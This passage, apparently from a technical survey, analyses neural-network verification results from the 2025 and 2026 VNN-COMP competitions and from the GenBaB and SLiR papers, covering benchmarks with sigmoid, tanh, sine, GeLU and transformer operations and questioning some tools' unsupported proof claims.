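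Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. If two tools give different answers, the one that reports a counterexample has to output it, and the organisers check it by running the network on it. They have no such check for a claimed proof, which counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. This matters most for the ViT results, because almost none of those instances have a counterexample that anyone can find.

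Each team chooses its tool's settings. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, teams had to do so before the organisers published the final instances. They already knew the benchmarks by then, and the dist-shift, cGAN and ViT sets date back to 2023, judging by their file names. NNV's developers say they adapt their method to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's say their tool needs no tuning. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions. Someone who runs one of these tools on a new network with default settings should expect somewhat worse results than those in the competition.

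### How the vote affects who takes part

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2024 competition. Since that year, the competition has had two tracks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. If fewer teams vote for it, but at least one does, it enters the extended track, which has its own ranking.

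Some teams enter the whole regular track and little or nothing else, so the vote on which benchmarks go in that track partly decides how many tools attempt each one. In 2025, ViT was in the extended track, and of the seven teams, only those of α,β-CROWN and PyRAT listed it, as part of entering every benchmark. The results also credit NeuralSAT with solved ViT instances that year. In 2026, the vote moved ViT into the regular track, and eight of the 13 teams entered ViT. The NeuralSAT and NNV teams did so by entering the whole regular track.

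Tools' abilities probably affect the vote too, since teams have little reason to vote for a benchmark their tool cannot handle. In 2026 only two to five tools solved anything on each of the six extended benchmarks. Besides the vote, one reason is that four of the six exist only in the new version of the property language, which not every tool could read.

### Which benchmarks contain smooth operations

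The overview table of benchmarks in both reports contains errors. It lists Yolo, an object detector, with ReLU and sigmoid activations, 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs. But Yolo has a single network, so its size cannot vary, and that network takes images of 52 by 52 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 8,112 inputs. Most of the row is evidently a copy of the row for NN4Sys, which gives 33,000 to 37 million parameters and the same range of inputs, and the sigmoids may have been copied too. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed Yolo, mentions no sigmoids and defines the property on the network's raw output. The 66 of 72 Yolo instances that α,β-CROWN verified in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how well it handles smooth operations.

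The LinearizeNN benchmark almost certainly contains no transformer, although the 2026 overview table lists a vision transformer among its networks. Bright, which supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations, solved all 60 LinearizeNN instances, as did nnenum, another ReLU tool. The table appears to be the previous year's with few changes, since it still has ViT in the extended track.

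The Collins Aerospace benchmark contains squares, but it has only six instances, all with counterexamples. Finding a counterexample requires running the network, not enclosing a square between lines, so these results don't measure how well a tool bounds squares. The Lyapunov benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, contains only ReLUs by design. Ml4acopf has sigmoids, squares and sines.

That leaves four benchmarks for this section. The figures are for 2026, and the time limits are averages.

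| Benchmark | Networks | Inputs | Smooth operations | Instances | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dist-shift | Image generator joined to a digit classifier | 792 | Sigmoid | 72 | 300 s |
| NN4Sys | 11 networks for databases and video streaming | 1–308 | Sigmoid, in some networks | 194 | 111 s |
| cGAN | 8 image generators, each joined to a network that checks the image | 5 | Those of a vision transformer, in some networks | 21 | 1,029 s |
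| ViT | 2 vision transformers | 3,072 | Softmax and products | 200 | 100 s |

The next table shows how many instances each tool solved in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the team did not enter the benchmark, and a zero means it entered but solved nothing. Wrong answers are in brackets.

| Tool | Dist-shift (72) | NN4Sys (194) | cGAN (21) | ViT (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 72 | 194 | 20 | 123 |
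| Vibecheck | 72 | 184 | 20 | 111 |
| PyRAT | 72 | 163 | 19 | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 72 | 121 | 16 | 63 |
| n2v | 72 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| CORA | 72 | 0 | 7 | – |
| SuperSimple | 61 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 57 | 31 | 11 | 0 |
| ACT | 65 (7 wrong) | – | – | 200, doubtful |
| SobolBox | 8 | – | 19 (2 wrong) | – |
| nnenum | – | 22 | 1 | – |
| Agate | 0 (8 wrong) | 0 (1 wrong) | 0 (18 wrong) | – |

Agate's wrong answers come at least partly from a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Its developer has since fixed it.

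### Dist-shift: sigmoids in an image generator

Most robustness benchmarks let every pixel change a little, independently of the others. The Marabou team built dist-shift to test a change that could occur in practice, a slant in a handwritten digit. In its network, a generator takes an image of a digit and a short code describing a distortion, and produces a slanted image. A classifier then identifies the digit. The property fixes the original image and lets the code vary within a ball around a typical distortion computed by another network. A proof shows that the classifier is correct for every image the generator can produce from those codes. It applies to real slanted digits only to the extent that the generator imitates them well.

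The network has 792 inputs. Each MNIST digit image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values, so the code presumably has eight. With the image fixed, only those eight vary, which makes the problem much smaller than the number of inputs suggests. The published descriptions do not specify where the sigmoids are. Generators commonly end in sigmoids because they keep each pixel between 0 and 1. There they would feed into the classifier, where the looseness of their bounding lines could grow from layer to layer.

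In 2025 α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 72 instances. Six tools did so in 2026, proving 64 properties and refuting eight. The benchmark no longer separates the strongest tools, apparently because most of its properties are easy to verify. SuperSimple verified 53 of the 64 true properties with bound propagation alone, on a machine without a GPU, so at most 11 instances needed splitting or tighter enclosures than SuperSimple uses.

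One tool, ACT, was credited with all 64 proofs but found a counterexample for only one of the eight false properties. It gave wrong answers on the other seven, meaning that for each it either claimed a proof or submitted a counterexample that failed the check.

### NN4Sys: networks inside databases and video players

The NN4Sys benchmark comes from the α,β-CROWN team and researchers at Northeastern University. Its networks do jobs that ordinary code usually does in computer systems. A learned index predicts where in a database a record is stored. A cardinality estimator predicts how many records match a query, so that the database can plan how to answer it. An adaptive-bitrate network chooses the quality of a video stream. Such a network can produce any output on an unusual input, and the surrounding system may not be able to handle it.

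For a learned index, the property is that every key in a given interval maps to a position in a given range. The other two kinds also have error bounds, along with monotonicity properties, which require the larger of two inputs to produce the larger output. To check monotonicity, a verifier has to bound two runs of the same network together, because the separate ranges of the two outputs will usually overlap even if the property is true.

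A real learned index is a tree of small networks in which the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Verifiers cannot easily handle this switching, so the benchmark uses one larger network instead, and a proof about that network does not carry over to the tree.

It is not clear how much of NN4Sys tests smooth operations. Ladner and colleagues list both ReLU and sigmoid for the benchmark but do not say which networks use which. They describe the learned indexes as ordinary fully connected networks and the other two kinds as more complicated. Nnenum, which handles only ReLU networks, verified 22 instances, so those very probably involve no sigmoid.

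If a sigmoid is the network's last operation and the property is a threshold on the output, a verifier can remove the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid is increasing, σ(z) ≤ t holds exactly when z ≤ ln(t/(1 − t)), so σ(z) ≤ 0.9 is equivalent to z ≤ ln 9 ≈ 2.197. Monotonicity properties also simplify, since σ(a) ≤ σ(b) exactly when a ≤ b. For these properties, a network whose only sigmoid comes last is therefore no harder to verify than the same network without it. Only sigmoids in the middle of a network require the relaxations that make smooth operations difficult to verify.

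The benchmark separates the tools well, whatever its share of sigmoids. α,β-CROWN verified all 194 instances in both 2025 and 2026. NeuralSAT solved 120 in 2025 and 121 in 2026 with the same version of its code, which suggests that the instances did not become easier. PyRAT went from 40 to 163, but its team had both switched from the machine without a GPU to one with a GPU and changed the tool, so the results do not show how much each change contributed.

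α,β-CROWN proved all 194 NN4Sys properties and no tool found a counterexample, so the benchmark cannot be used to detect a verifier that wrongly claims proofs. SuperSimple, which uses bound propagation without splitting, verified only 26 instances. Input splitting suits many NN4Sys problems because the networks have few inputs and the properties can cover wide input intervals.

### cGAN: checking an image generator against its instructions

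cGAN stands for conditional generative adversarial network. In this benchmark, by Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, such a network generates images from a car's camera with another vehicle ahead. One input sets the distance to that vehicle, and four more control the surroundings. A second network, the discriminator, takes the generated image and estimates the distance. The verifier gets both networks joined into one, so the generated image, 32 or 64 pixels wide, is just a hidden layer.

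The property limits the five inputs to small ranges and requires the estimated distance to stay within a slightly larger range around the requested distance. A proof shows that the generator and the discriminator agree about the distance for all inputs in those ranges, but not that a person would see a vehicle at that distance in the image, because the two networks could make the same mistake.

The networks have only five inputs, so input splitting is practical even for the largest, which has 68 million parameters. This explains why the tools can succeed here yet struggle with the much smaller networks in the ViT benchmark, which have at most 76,000 parameters but 3,072 inputs.

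Three tools solved all 21 instances in 2025. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 in that year's version of the set, verifying eight properties and finding counterexamples to 12. More than half of the properties are therefore false, so a tool can score well without proving anything. NNV solved 11 instances, CORA seven and n2v six, all by finding counterexamples. Only four tools that compute sound bounds proved any property. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT proved eight each, and NeuralSAT proved four.

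SobolBox got credit for nine proofs, one more than the best sound tools, although its "holds" answers are not proofs. The ninth is probably the one instance that no sound tool settled. On two other instances it answered "holds" although a counterexample existed, and the two penalties cancelled its score on the benchmark. Without those errors, it would have kept the points for the unproven ninth answer.

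The eight provable properties are too few to rank the verifiers. Ladner and colleagues do not break the cGAN results down into convolutional and transformer networks, so it is unclear how many of the proofs involved a transformer.

### ViT: two small transformers and a demanding filter

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the ViT benchmark to encourage work on transformers and based it on its GenBaB research. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, several attention heads compute how strongly each patch should draw on each of the others. Each head multiplies numbers derived from the patches to get the scores that go into the softmax, so each layer has products both before and after the softmax.

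The benchmark has two models, both trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

| | PGD_2_3_16 | IBP_3_3_8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch width in pixels | 16 | 8 |
| ε used in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the bound-based training term | 0 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The names combine the training method with the number of layers, the number of heads and the patch width. An image 32 pixels wide gives four patches of width 16, or sixteen of width 8. Each head computes a weight for every pair of patches, so the first model has about 4² × 3 × 2 = 96 attention weights and the second about 16² × 3 × 3 = 2,304, leaving aside any extra token that stands for the whole image. The verifier therefore has many more smooth operations to enclose in the second model, though that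 model's training partly compensates. Both models learned mainly from images altered by a PGD attack, but the second also had a small penalty based on interval bounds, the crudest kind, which favors weights that keep the intervals narrow.

The team made the models small because transformers are hard to verify. It also replaced layer normalisation, which most transformers use, with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation is a linear operation after training because its constants are fixed, whereas layer normalisation divides by a number computed from the current input, and a verifier has to bound that division.

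These concessions lowered the transformers' accuracy. The 2026 competition also had a benchmark of convolutional ReLU networks for the same ten classes. One of them classified 83.54% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.04% at ε = 2/255. That 66.04% is higher than either transformer's accuracy without a proof, even though the perturbation was twice as large as the one used for the transformers.

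The instances come from test images at ε = 1/255. The team removed every image for which a PGD attack found a counterexample, using 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. It also removed every image that ordinary bound propagation could verify. It then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each model.

Because of this filter, the 61.5% that α,β-CROWN solved is a share of only the images that were neither easy to attack nor easy to verify. The share among all test images could be much higher or lower. The filter also used one particular bounding method, so the benchmark does not show whether a tool that bounds transformers differently would solve the removed images or fail on them. Almost every remaining property is probably true, and the team warns that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers.

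### What the tools achieved on ViT

In 2025 α,β-CROWN verified 125 of the 200 transformer instances, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. In 2026 all three verified fewer, with 123, 70 and 63 respectively. NeuralSAT ran the same code in both years, so its drop of four could come from the selection of images or from the machine, and α,β-CROWN's drop of two is not meaningful. PyRAT verified 13 fewer, although it improved greatly on NN4Sys in the same year. The new machine or the changes to the tool may have helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other.

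Vibecheck solved 111 instances in its first year, close to α,β-CROWN's total. N2v solved 20, and Ladner and colleagues do not report whether its probabilistic method produced any of those 20 answers.

On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses ReLU networks, α,β-CROWN verified 127 of the 167 instances for which no tool found a counterexample, or 76%, compared with 62% on ViT. Both benchmarks have 200 instances, 3,072 inputs and 100-second time limits, and the same team removed the images that ordinary bound propagation could verify. The CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, more than thirty times as many as the transformers. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in training, accuracy and number of classes, but it suggests that size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

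ACT was credited with all 200 ViT instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but this is very probably not a real set of proofs. In the published running times for the first 86 instances, ACT took between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds on every one, including about 40 that no other tool solved in 100 seconds. If its bounds on transformers were that much tighter than other tools' bounds, one would expect some sign of it elsewhere, but on CIFAR-100 ACT verified 35 instances and α,β-CROWN verified 127.

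All 200 properties could still be true, since a strong attack had failed on each. ACT received full credit because nobody had a counterexample and the competition's rules require no evidence for a claimed proof. On dist-shift, ACT was wrong on seven of the eight false properties. A transformer instance with a known counterexample would have been a useful test. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that a separate program can check as a long-term goal for the competition, and ACT's result is a good reason to pursue it.

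ACT's 200 also lowered the other tools' scores on the ViT benchmark, because the organisers scale scores relative to the best tool's. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 instead of 61.5, and Vibecheck about 90 instead of 55.5. The first four places in the overall ranking would have been the same.

### Timeouts, "unknown" and errors

The reason a tool left an instance unsolved matters to users. A timeout might go away with more time or a faster machine, an "unknown" calls for a better method, and a crash or an unsupported operation needs a programmer. The competition gives zero points in all three cases, and Ladner and colleagues print the same dash for each in their table of running times. In their results by benchmark, they leave out any tool that timed out on every instance, but they do not say whether they also leave out tools that crashed or returned "unknown" on every instance.

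SuperSimple entered cGAN but solved nothing, although it starts with an attack and 12 of the 21 properties have counterexamples. NNV, whose search for counterexamples starts with simple simulations, found 11 of them. SuperSimple's attack would surely have found some too if it had run properly, so it probably crashed or ran out of time on a machine without a GPU.

SuperSimple's zero on ViT is also ambiguous. An error or a timeout on the slower machine is at least as likely as adjustable lines without splitting failing to verify any of the 200 instances. α,β-CROWN, which uses the same library, solved many of them in about 1.4 seconds, which leaves little time for splitting. SuperSimple's result is therefore not good evidence of what splitting contributes on transformers.

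α,β-CROWN left 77 ViT instances unsolved, probably mostly because of timeouts, since branch-and-bound normally continues until the time runs out. It solved about half of the first 86 instances. Roughly three quarters of these solutions took less than four seconds, and nearly all the others took between 22 and 56 seconds. None clearly came in the last 40 seconds before the 100-second limit. If this pattern holds for all instances, doubling the limit would add few proofs, and the remaining instances would require tighter bounds or better splits. However, the first 86 may all belong to the same model, and the pattern may not hold for the other model.

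Combining tools would not have helped much either. In the same 86 instances, the other tools apart from ACT appear to have solved only instances that α,β-CROWN also solved. The tools use very different methods, from zonotopes to clause learning, yet they fail on the same images. The unsolved properties may be close to false, with a true minimum only slightly above zero, which would make them hard for any method. Alternatively, all the tools may enclose the softmax and the products too loosely. The competition's results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, since nobody knows the true minimum for any unsolved instance.

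## Experiments on image classifiers with sigmoid, tanh, sine and GeLU activations

Competition results mix the effects of bounding, splitting, tuning and hardware. In the GenBaB paper, Shi and colleagues isolated the effect of splitting by running the same verifier with and without it on 20 small image classifiers. Eight of these classify handwritten digits from MNIST and come from earlier verification papers. The other twelve classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and Shi and colleagues trained them for the experiment. Splitting raised the number of verified instances from 553 to 585 out of 800 on the digits, and from 271 to 558 out of 1,200 on the photographs. Much of this difference comes from how Shi and colleagues chose the instances and trained the networks.

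### Eight digit classifiers

Müller and colleagues used the eight MNIST networks to test PRIMA, and Shi and colleagues kept their settings. A 6×100 network has six layers of 100 hidden neurons each, and ConvSmall is a small convolutional network. The instances are the first 100 images of the MNIST test set, with one ε for each network. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.015 is just under four of the 256 grey levels, and 0.002 is about half a level.

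Shi and colleagues ran a PGD (projected gradient descent) attack to find an upper limit on the number of instances a verifier could solve. The attack changes the image step by step in the direction that most reduces the correct class's lead. If it finds a counterexample, no sound verifier can prove the property, so the limit is the number of images that survive the attack. This limit may be too high because the attack can miss counterexamples. The table shows the number of images verified out of 100, and a dash means there is no result.

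| Network | ε | DeepPoly | PRIMA | VeriNet | Marabou | CROWN, fixed lines | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | GenBaB | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 65 | 65 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 0.012 | 43 | 73 | 81 | 75 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid 9×100 | 0.015 | 38 | 56 | 56 | 96, doubtful | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid ConvSmall | 0.014 | 30 | 51 | – | 63 | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
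| Tanh 6×100 | 0.006 | 38 | 61 | 31 | – | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh 6×200 | 0.002 | 39 | 68 | 30 | – | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh 9×100 | 0.006 | 18 | 52 | 16 | – | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh ConvSmall | 0.005 | 16 | 30 | – | – | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

No tool verified more instances than GenBaB on any of the networks, except for Marabou's count of 96, which is above the limit of 92 set by the attack. Most of GenBaB's lead comes from adjusting its bounding lines for each instance. CROWN, which uses fixed lines, verified 371 instances. Adjusting the lines raised that to 553, and splitting brought the total to 585, compared with 444 for PRIMA.

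VeriNet also splits neurons, but on the three tanh networks where it ran, it verified fewer than half as many instances as α,β-CROWN did without splitting. On the sigmoid networks, it verified about as many. Splitting therefore does not always make up for weaker bounds. DeepPoly and CROWN differ in their choice of fixed lines, which also affects the results. On sigmoid 6×100, CROWN verified 53 instances and DeepPoly 30, but on tanh 6×100, CROWN verified 18 and DeepPoly 38.

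Small differences between tools in this table mean little. Shi and colleagues ran VeriNet themselves but copied the results for DeepPoly, PRIMA and Marabou from earlier papers, which may have used faster or slower machines.

GenBaB proved 585 images robust, against an upper bound of 766 from the attack, which leaves 181 images that no one has shown to be robust or not robust. Only five of these come from the sigmoid ConvSmall network, while 37 come from the tanh 9×100 network.

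### Why splitting added nothing on two networks

On sigmoid 9×100 and tanh 6×100, GenBaB verified as many instances as α,β-CROWN without splitting, although the upper limit set by the attack was about 30 instances higher on each. Shi and colleagues explain that the bounds on the remaining instances are typically too loose before the first split. They suspect this is because the training did not aim at robustness.

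A simplified calculation shows why a loose initial bound makes verification so much harder. Suppose every split raises the lower bound on h by 0.05. If the bound starts at −0.25, the verifier needs five splits on every path, which gives 32 subproblems. If it starts at −2, the verifier needs 40 splits on every path, which gives about a trillion. A GPU can solve the first case almost at once but would not finish the second within any practical time limit. Real splits raise the bound by varying amounts, but the number of subproblems still grows exponentially with the initial gap, so verifiers tend to solve an instance quickly or not at all.

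Wide intervals in the later layers also stay wide, since GenBaB recomputes only the interval of the neuron it splits. Better lines would not help much here. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) presents α-sig, a method that adjusts its lines among the tightest possible enclosures of a single sigmoid. Its final bounds were only marginally tighter than those of α-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that adjusts lines, though it computed them much faster. The method started from loose intervals, and the paper concludes that the benefit of tight lines depends on good pre-activation intervals.

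### Twelve classifiers for photographs

For CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four activations in broadly the same way, so that the comparison would not depend on networks from different sources. They set ε to 1/255 and allowed 300 seconds per instance on one GTX 1080 Ti, a 2017 graphics card.

They also filtered the test images, much as the competition's ViT benchmark does. For each network, they removed the images for which the PGD attack found an adversarial example and those that CROWN verified with fixed lines, then kept the first 100 that remained.

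| Network | Verified without splitting | Verified by GenBaB | Unsolved by GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 58 | 42 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 24 | 76 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 64 | 36 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 50 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 49 | 51 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 10 | 90 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 60 | 40 |
| Sine 4×200 | 2 | 35 | 65 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 22 | 78 |
| GeLU 4×100 | 44 | 82 | 18 |
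| GeLU 4×200 | 33 | 65 | 35 |
| GeLU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 61 |
| **All twelve** | **271** | **558** | **642** |

Splitting helped on every network, but by very different amounts. The number of verified instances rose from 4 to 60 on sine 4×100, but only from 6 to 10 on tanh 6×100. Across the three sine networks, it rose from 10 to 117. Shi and colleagues observe that splitting helps most on strongly nonlinear functions. On sine, adjusting the lines verifies almost no instances that fixed lines miss, so nearly all the possible improvement has to come from splitting.

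GenBaB left 642 instances unsolved, more than half. The attack failed on all of them, so many of these properties are probably true.

The counts would rise somewhat with more time. GenBaB's total keeps growing as the time limit increases, whereas the verifier without splitting solves its instances early and gains nothing from the remaining time. A current graphics card would also process more subproblems in 300 seconds.

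No rival tool that splits neurons appears in this comparison. VeriNet is missing because all twelve networks are too large for its solver without a licence, which the vendor had refused. Shi and colleagues had not obtained code to run Marabou's sigmoid method on these networks. PRIMA verified none of the 600 instances on the six sigmoid and tanh networks, and it cannot handle sine or GeLU. The table therefore shows what splitting adds to α,β-CROWN, but not whether GenBaB splits better than VeriNet or Marabou would on networks of this size.

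### What the filter does to the percentages

GenBaB's 58 on sigmoid 4×100 is a percentage of the images left in the benchmark after removing those that an attack breaks or fixed lines verify, not of all images tested. Suppose two networks are each tested on 1,000 images, and the attack breaks 500 on each. Fixed lines verify 400 of the remaining images on the first network, leaving 100 for the benchmark, and 50 on the second, leaving 450. If GenBaB solves 58% of the benchmark images for each network, the first is provably robust on 458 images and the second on 311, but the benchmark reports 58% for both.

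The filter also makes splitting look more valuable than it would on a random sample. It removes every image that CROWN can verify with fixed lines, so that method scores 0 on every network. In the hypothetical network with 400 easy images, a rise from 28 to 58 verified images among the filtered hundred is a rise from 428 to 458 overall, or 7%.

The digit results allow a rough check on real data. The attack left 766 digit images, of which fixed lines verified 371, so a filter would have kept about 395. Of those, α,β-CROWN without splitting verified about 182, or 46%, and GenBaB about 214, or 54%. The same calculation on the photographs gives 23% and 47%. Filtering accounts for part of the difference between the two sets, but splitting still helped more on the photographs, and the networks' training is a likely reason.

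This filter is reasonable for comparing verifiers, because instances that every tool or no tool can solve don't help distinguish them. Estimating how much of a network's behaviour is provable also requires the results for the instances the filter removed.

### Width and depth

Wider networks are harder to verify. With four layers and sine activations, GenBaB verified 60 instances at width 100, 35 at width 200 and 22 at width 500. With GeLU, it verified 82, 65 and 39 at the same widths. With sigmoid, the number fell from 58 at width 100 to 24 at width 500. A wider network has more neurons with loose linear bounds, and each split tightens the bounds of only one neuron. Each bound also takes longer to compute, so the verifier makes fewer splits within the 300-second time limit.

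Shi and colleagues measure this by the largest network on which a method still verifies at least 20 instances. GenBaB reaches the sine 4×500 network, where it verifies 22, while α,β-CROWN without splitting already falls short on the 4×100 network, where it verifies 4. The measure depends on how the instances were filtered, but the gap is so large that a different filter would be unlikely to reverse it.

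The effect of depth is less regular. GenBaB's count fell from 49 to 10 on tanh but rose from 58 to 64 on sigmoid when the networks went from four layers to six. The filter may explain the rise, because fixed lines give looser bounds in a deeper network and verify fewer images, which leaves more moderately easy ones in the set. On the digit networks, which have no such filter, GenBaB's count fell for both activations from six layers to nine at the same ε, from 71 to 62 on sigmoid and from 65 to 59 on tanh, while the attack's limit hardly changed.

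Tanh may suffer more partly because of its shape. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, it is a sigmoid with twice the height and half the width. Its maximum slope is 1, four times the sigmoid's, and its maximum second derivative is eight times the sigmoid's. On an interval of width 1 where the curve bends only one way, the gap between the chord and the parallel tangent can therefore reach about 0.1, compared with 0.012 for a sigmoid. The steeper slope also passes more of the looseness on to the next layer. Training can offset these effects by producing smaller weights, so the shape alone is not a conclusive explanation.

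### Which part of GenBaB does the work

Shi and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with parts of GenBaB switched off. The plainest version always cuts an interval in the middle and picks neurons with a score adapted from BaBSR, the older method for ReLU networks. A second version replaces that score with BBPS, GenBaB's own estimate of how much each split would improve the bound. The full version adds the cut points that the tool computes in advance. These are the totals for each activation:

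| Version | Sigmoid (400) | Tanh (200) | Sine (300) | GeLU (300) | All (1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 126 | 31 | 10 | 104 | 271 |
| Plain splitting | 138 | 42 | 24 | 157 | 361 |
| With BBPS | 193 | 58 | 111 | 169 | 531 |
| With BBPS and precomputed cuts | 196 | 59 | 117 | 186 | 558 |

The choice of which neuron to split matters most. Plain splitting added 90 verified instances, and BBPS added another 170 while still splitting at the midpoint. On the sine networks, plain splitting verified 24 instances and BBPS verified 111. BBPS did worse than the adapted BaBSR score on only one network, GeLU 4×500, where it verified 36 instances instead of 39.

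BaBSR carries the bounds back only to the layer before the split neuron and drops the remaining linear term. In *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*, an earlier draft of the GenBaB paper, Shi, Jin and colleagues explain that this term is negligible in ReLU networks but important for smooth operations. An experiment with a small convolutional ReLU network supports the claim about ReLU. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, α,β-CROWN verified 45.6% with BaBSR and 46.0% with BBPS. Current tools usually add a backup score, which ranks neurons by the intercept of their upper line when the main score is tiny. With it, both methods verified 46.2%. Testing a new score only on ReLU networks could easily miss an improvement as large as the one on sine networks.

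The precomputed cuts raised the number of verified instances by 27, including 17 on the GeLU networks. This may be because GeLU is almost flat well to the left of 0 and close to the line y = z well to the right, so nearly all of its bend lies near 0. On the interval from −1 to 5, the smallest possible area between a lower and an upper line is about 3.3. Cutting at the midpoint, 2, leaves the whole bend in the left piece and reduces the total area to about 1.7, while the best cut, just above 0, reduces it to about 0.5. For the sigmoid on the interval from −2 to 4, the difference is much smaller, with an area of 0.35 for the midpoint and 0.25 for the best cut. On the four sigmoid networks, the precomputed cuts added only three verified instances.

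The table of cuts covers only intervals between −5 and 5, so it probably helps less in networks with very wide intervals. For functions with one input, the table uses steps of 0.01. The earlier draft had no table and cut each interval into three equal pieces, which gives tighter lines per split but creates three subproblems to bound instead of two.

Shi and colleagues did not test the precomputed cuts with the older score, so the gain of 27 comes on top of a good score and could be larger or smaller with a poor one.

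### Larger perturbations and a residual network

The next table repeats the experiment on the 4×100 networks with larger ε. Each cell gives the number verified without splitting, then the number verified with GenBaB.

| Activation | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 33 → 56 | 16 → 37 |
| Tanh | 25 → 49 | 15 → 26 | 11 → 19 |
| Sine | 4 → 60 | 11 → 65 | 2 → 22 |
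| GeLU | 44 → 82 | 39 → 65 | 34 → 35 |

Splitting still helps at every ε, though with GeLU at 8/255 it added only one instance. All the counts fall at 8/255, but the count for sine rises from 60 to 65 between 1/255 and 2/255, even though a larger ε widens every interval. This can happen because filtering leaves a different set of images at each ε, so counts can be compared within one ε but only loosely between them. Shi and colleagues do not give the number of images left at the larger ε. If few remained for GeLU at 8/255, the 35 verified could be a large share of them.

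The 20 networks contain no residual connections, which large image classifiers commonly use, so Shi and colleagues also tested a GeLU network with two residual blocks, trained with ε = 2/255. GenBaB verified 74 instances on this network, and α,β-CROWN without splitting verified 24. The network has six convolutional and fully connected layers in total and the same layout as a ReLU network from an earlier α,β-CROWN paper. It is very small compared with the image classifiers people use in practice.

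### What adversarial training contributes

Shi and colleagues trained all twelve photograph networks on images altered by a PGD attack. At each training step, the attack took seven steps to find a change within 1/255 that made the network perform badly, and the network then learned to classify the altered image correctly. They did this because networks without such training are known to fail under tiny changes and cannot be verified unless ε, the maximum allowed change, is much smaller.

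The training makes more of the properties true, because fewer images have a counterexample within ε. It may also make true properties easier to prove, since a network that responds less to small changes tends to have narrower intervals and a larger lead for the correct class. The filter removes most of the first effect by dropping images with known counterexamples, so the results mainly reflect how easy the properties are to prove.

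Verification can fall well short of the attack results on networks not trained for robustness, such as the digit networks. On tanh 6×200, the attack found no counterexample for 97 of the 100 images at an ε of half a grey level, but GenBaB verified only 78. The attack results suggest that almost all of the properties are true and that GenBaB failed to prove some of them. The digit and photograph networks differ in data, size and ε as well as in training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training. The comparison is still consistent with Shi and colleagues' explanation for the two digit networks on which splitting added nothing.

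The results on photographs are optimistic for ordinary networks because they come from small networks trained with the same ε at which the verifier later had to prove robustness. An existing classifier would need either a much smaller ε or retraining, which usually lowers accuracy.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later papers improve on parts of this work, but mostly on other networks, so their counts cannot be compared directly with GenBaB's 558. The closest comparison is in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026). Its method, SLiR, replaces the hand-designed linear bounds for each activation with a general procedure and does no splitting.

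SLiR picks a slope m for the upper line and then moves the line up just enough to clear the curve, which makes its intercept the largest value of f(z) − mz on the interval. The lower line's intercept is the smallest value. Any slope gives a valid line, so the verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient steps without proving validity again each time. For the sigmoid on the interval from −2 to 4, a slope of 0.14539 gives a lower line with intercept 0.40044, the same line as in the small network at the start. For sigmoid and tanh, a formula gives the points to check for the largest and smallest values. For functions without such a formula, SLiR encloses the curve once between chains of straight segments and uses those instead. The bounding formulas for the activations that both methods support take 1,340 lines of code in α-CROWN and 154 in SLiR.

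Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on larger versions of the digit networks, with six layers of 500 neurons each, using 100 images and ε = 8/255. This ε is about twice that used for the sigmoid 6×100 network and five times that used for the tanh 6×100 network. With sigmoid, SLiR and α-CROWN both verified 33 images. With tanh, SLiR verified 21 and α-CROWN 20. For these two activations, the existing lines are evidently close to the best possible single lines.

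The gains are larger on other activations. Swish multiplies its input by a sigmoid, LiSHT multiplies its input by a tanh, and Mish is a more complicated function related to both. Kern and colleagues used small convolutional networks from earlier work, again with 100 images each, at ε = 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | PGD limit | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GeLU | 92 | 70 | 75 |
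| MNIST, Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 |
| MNIST, Mish | 92 | 6 | 66 |
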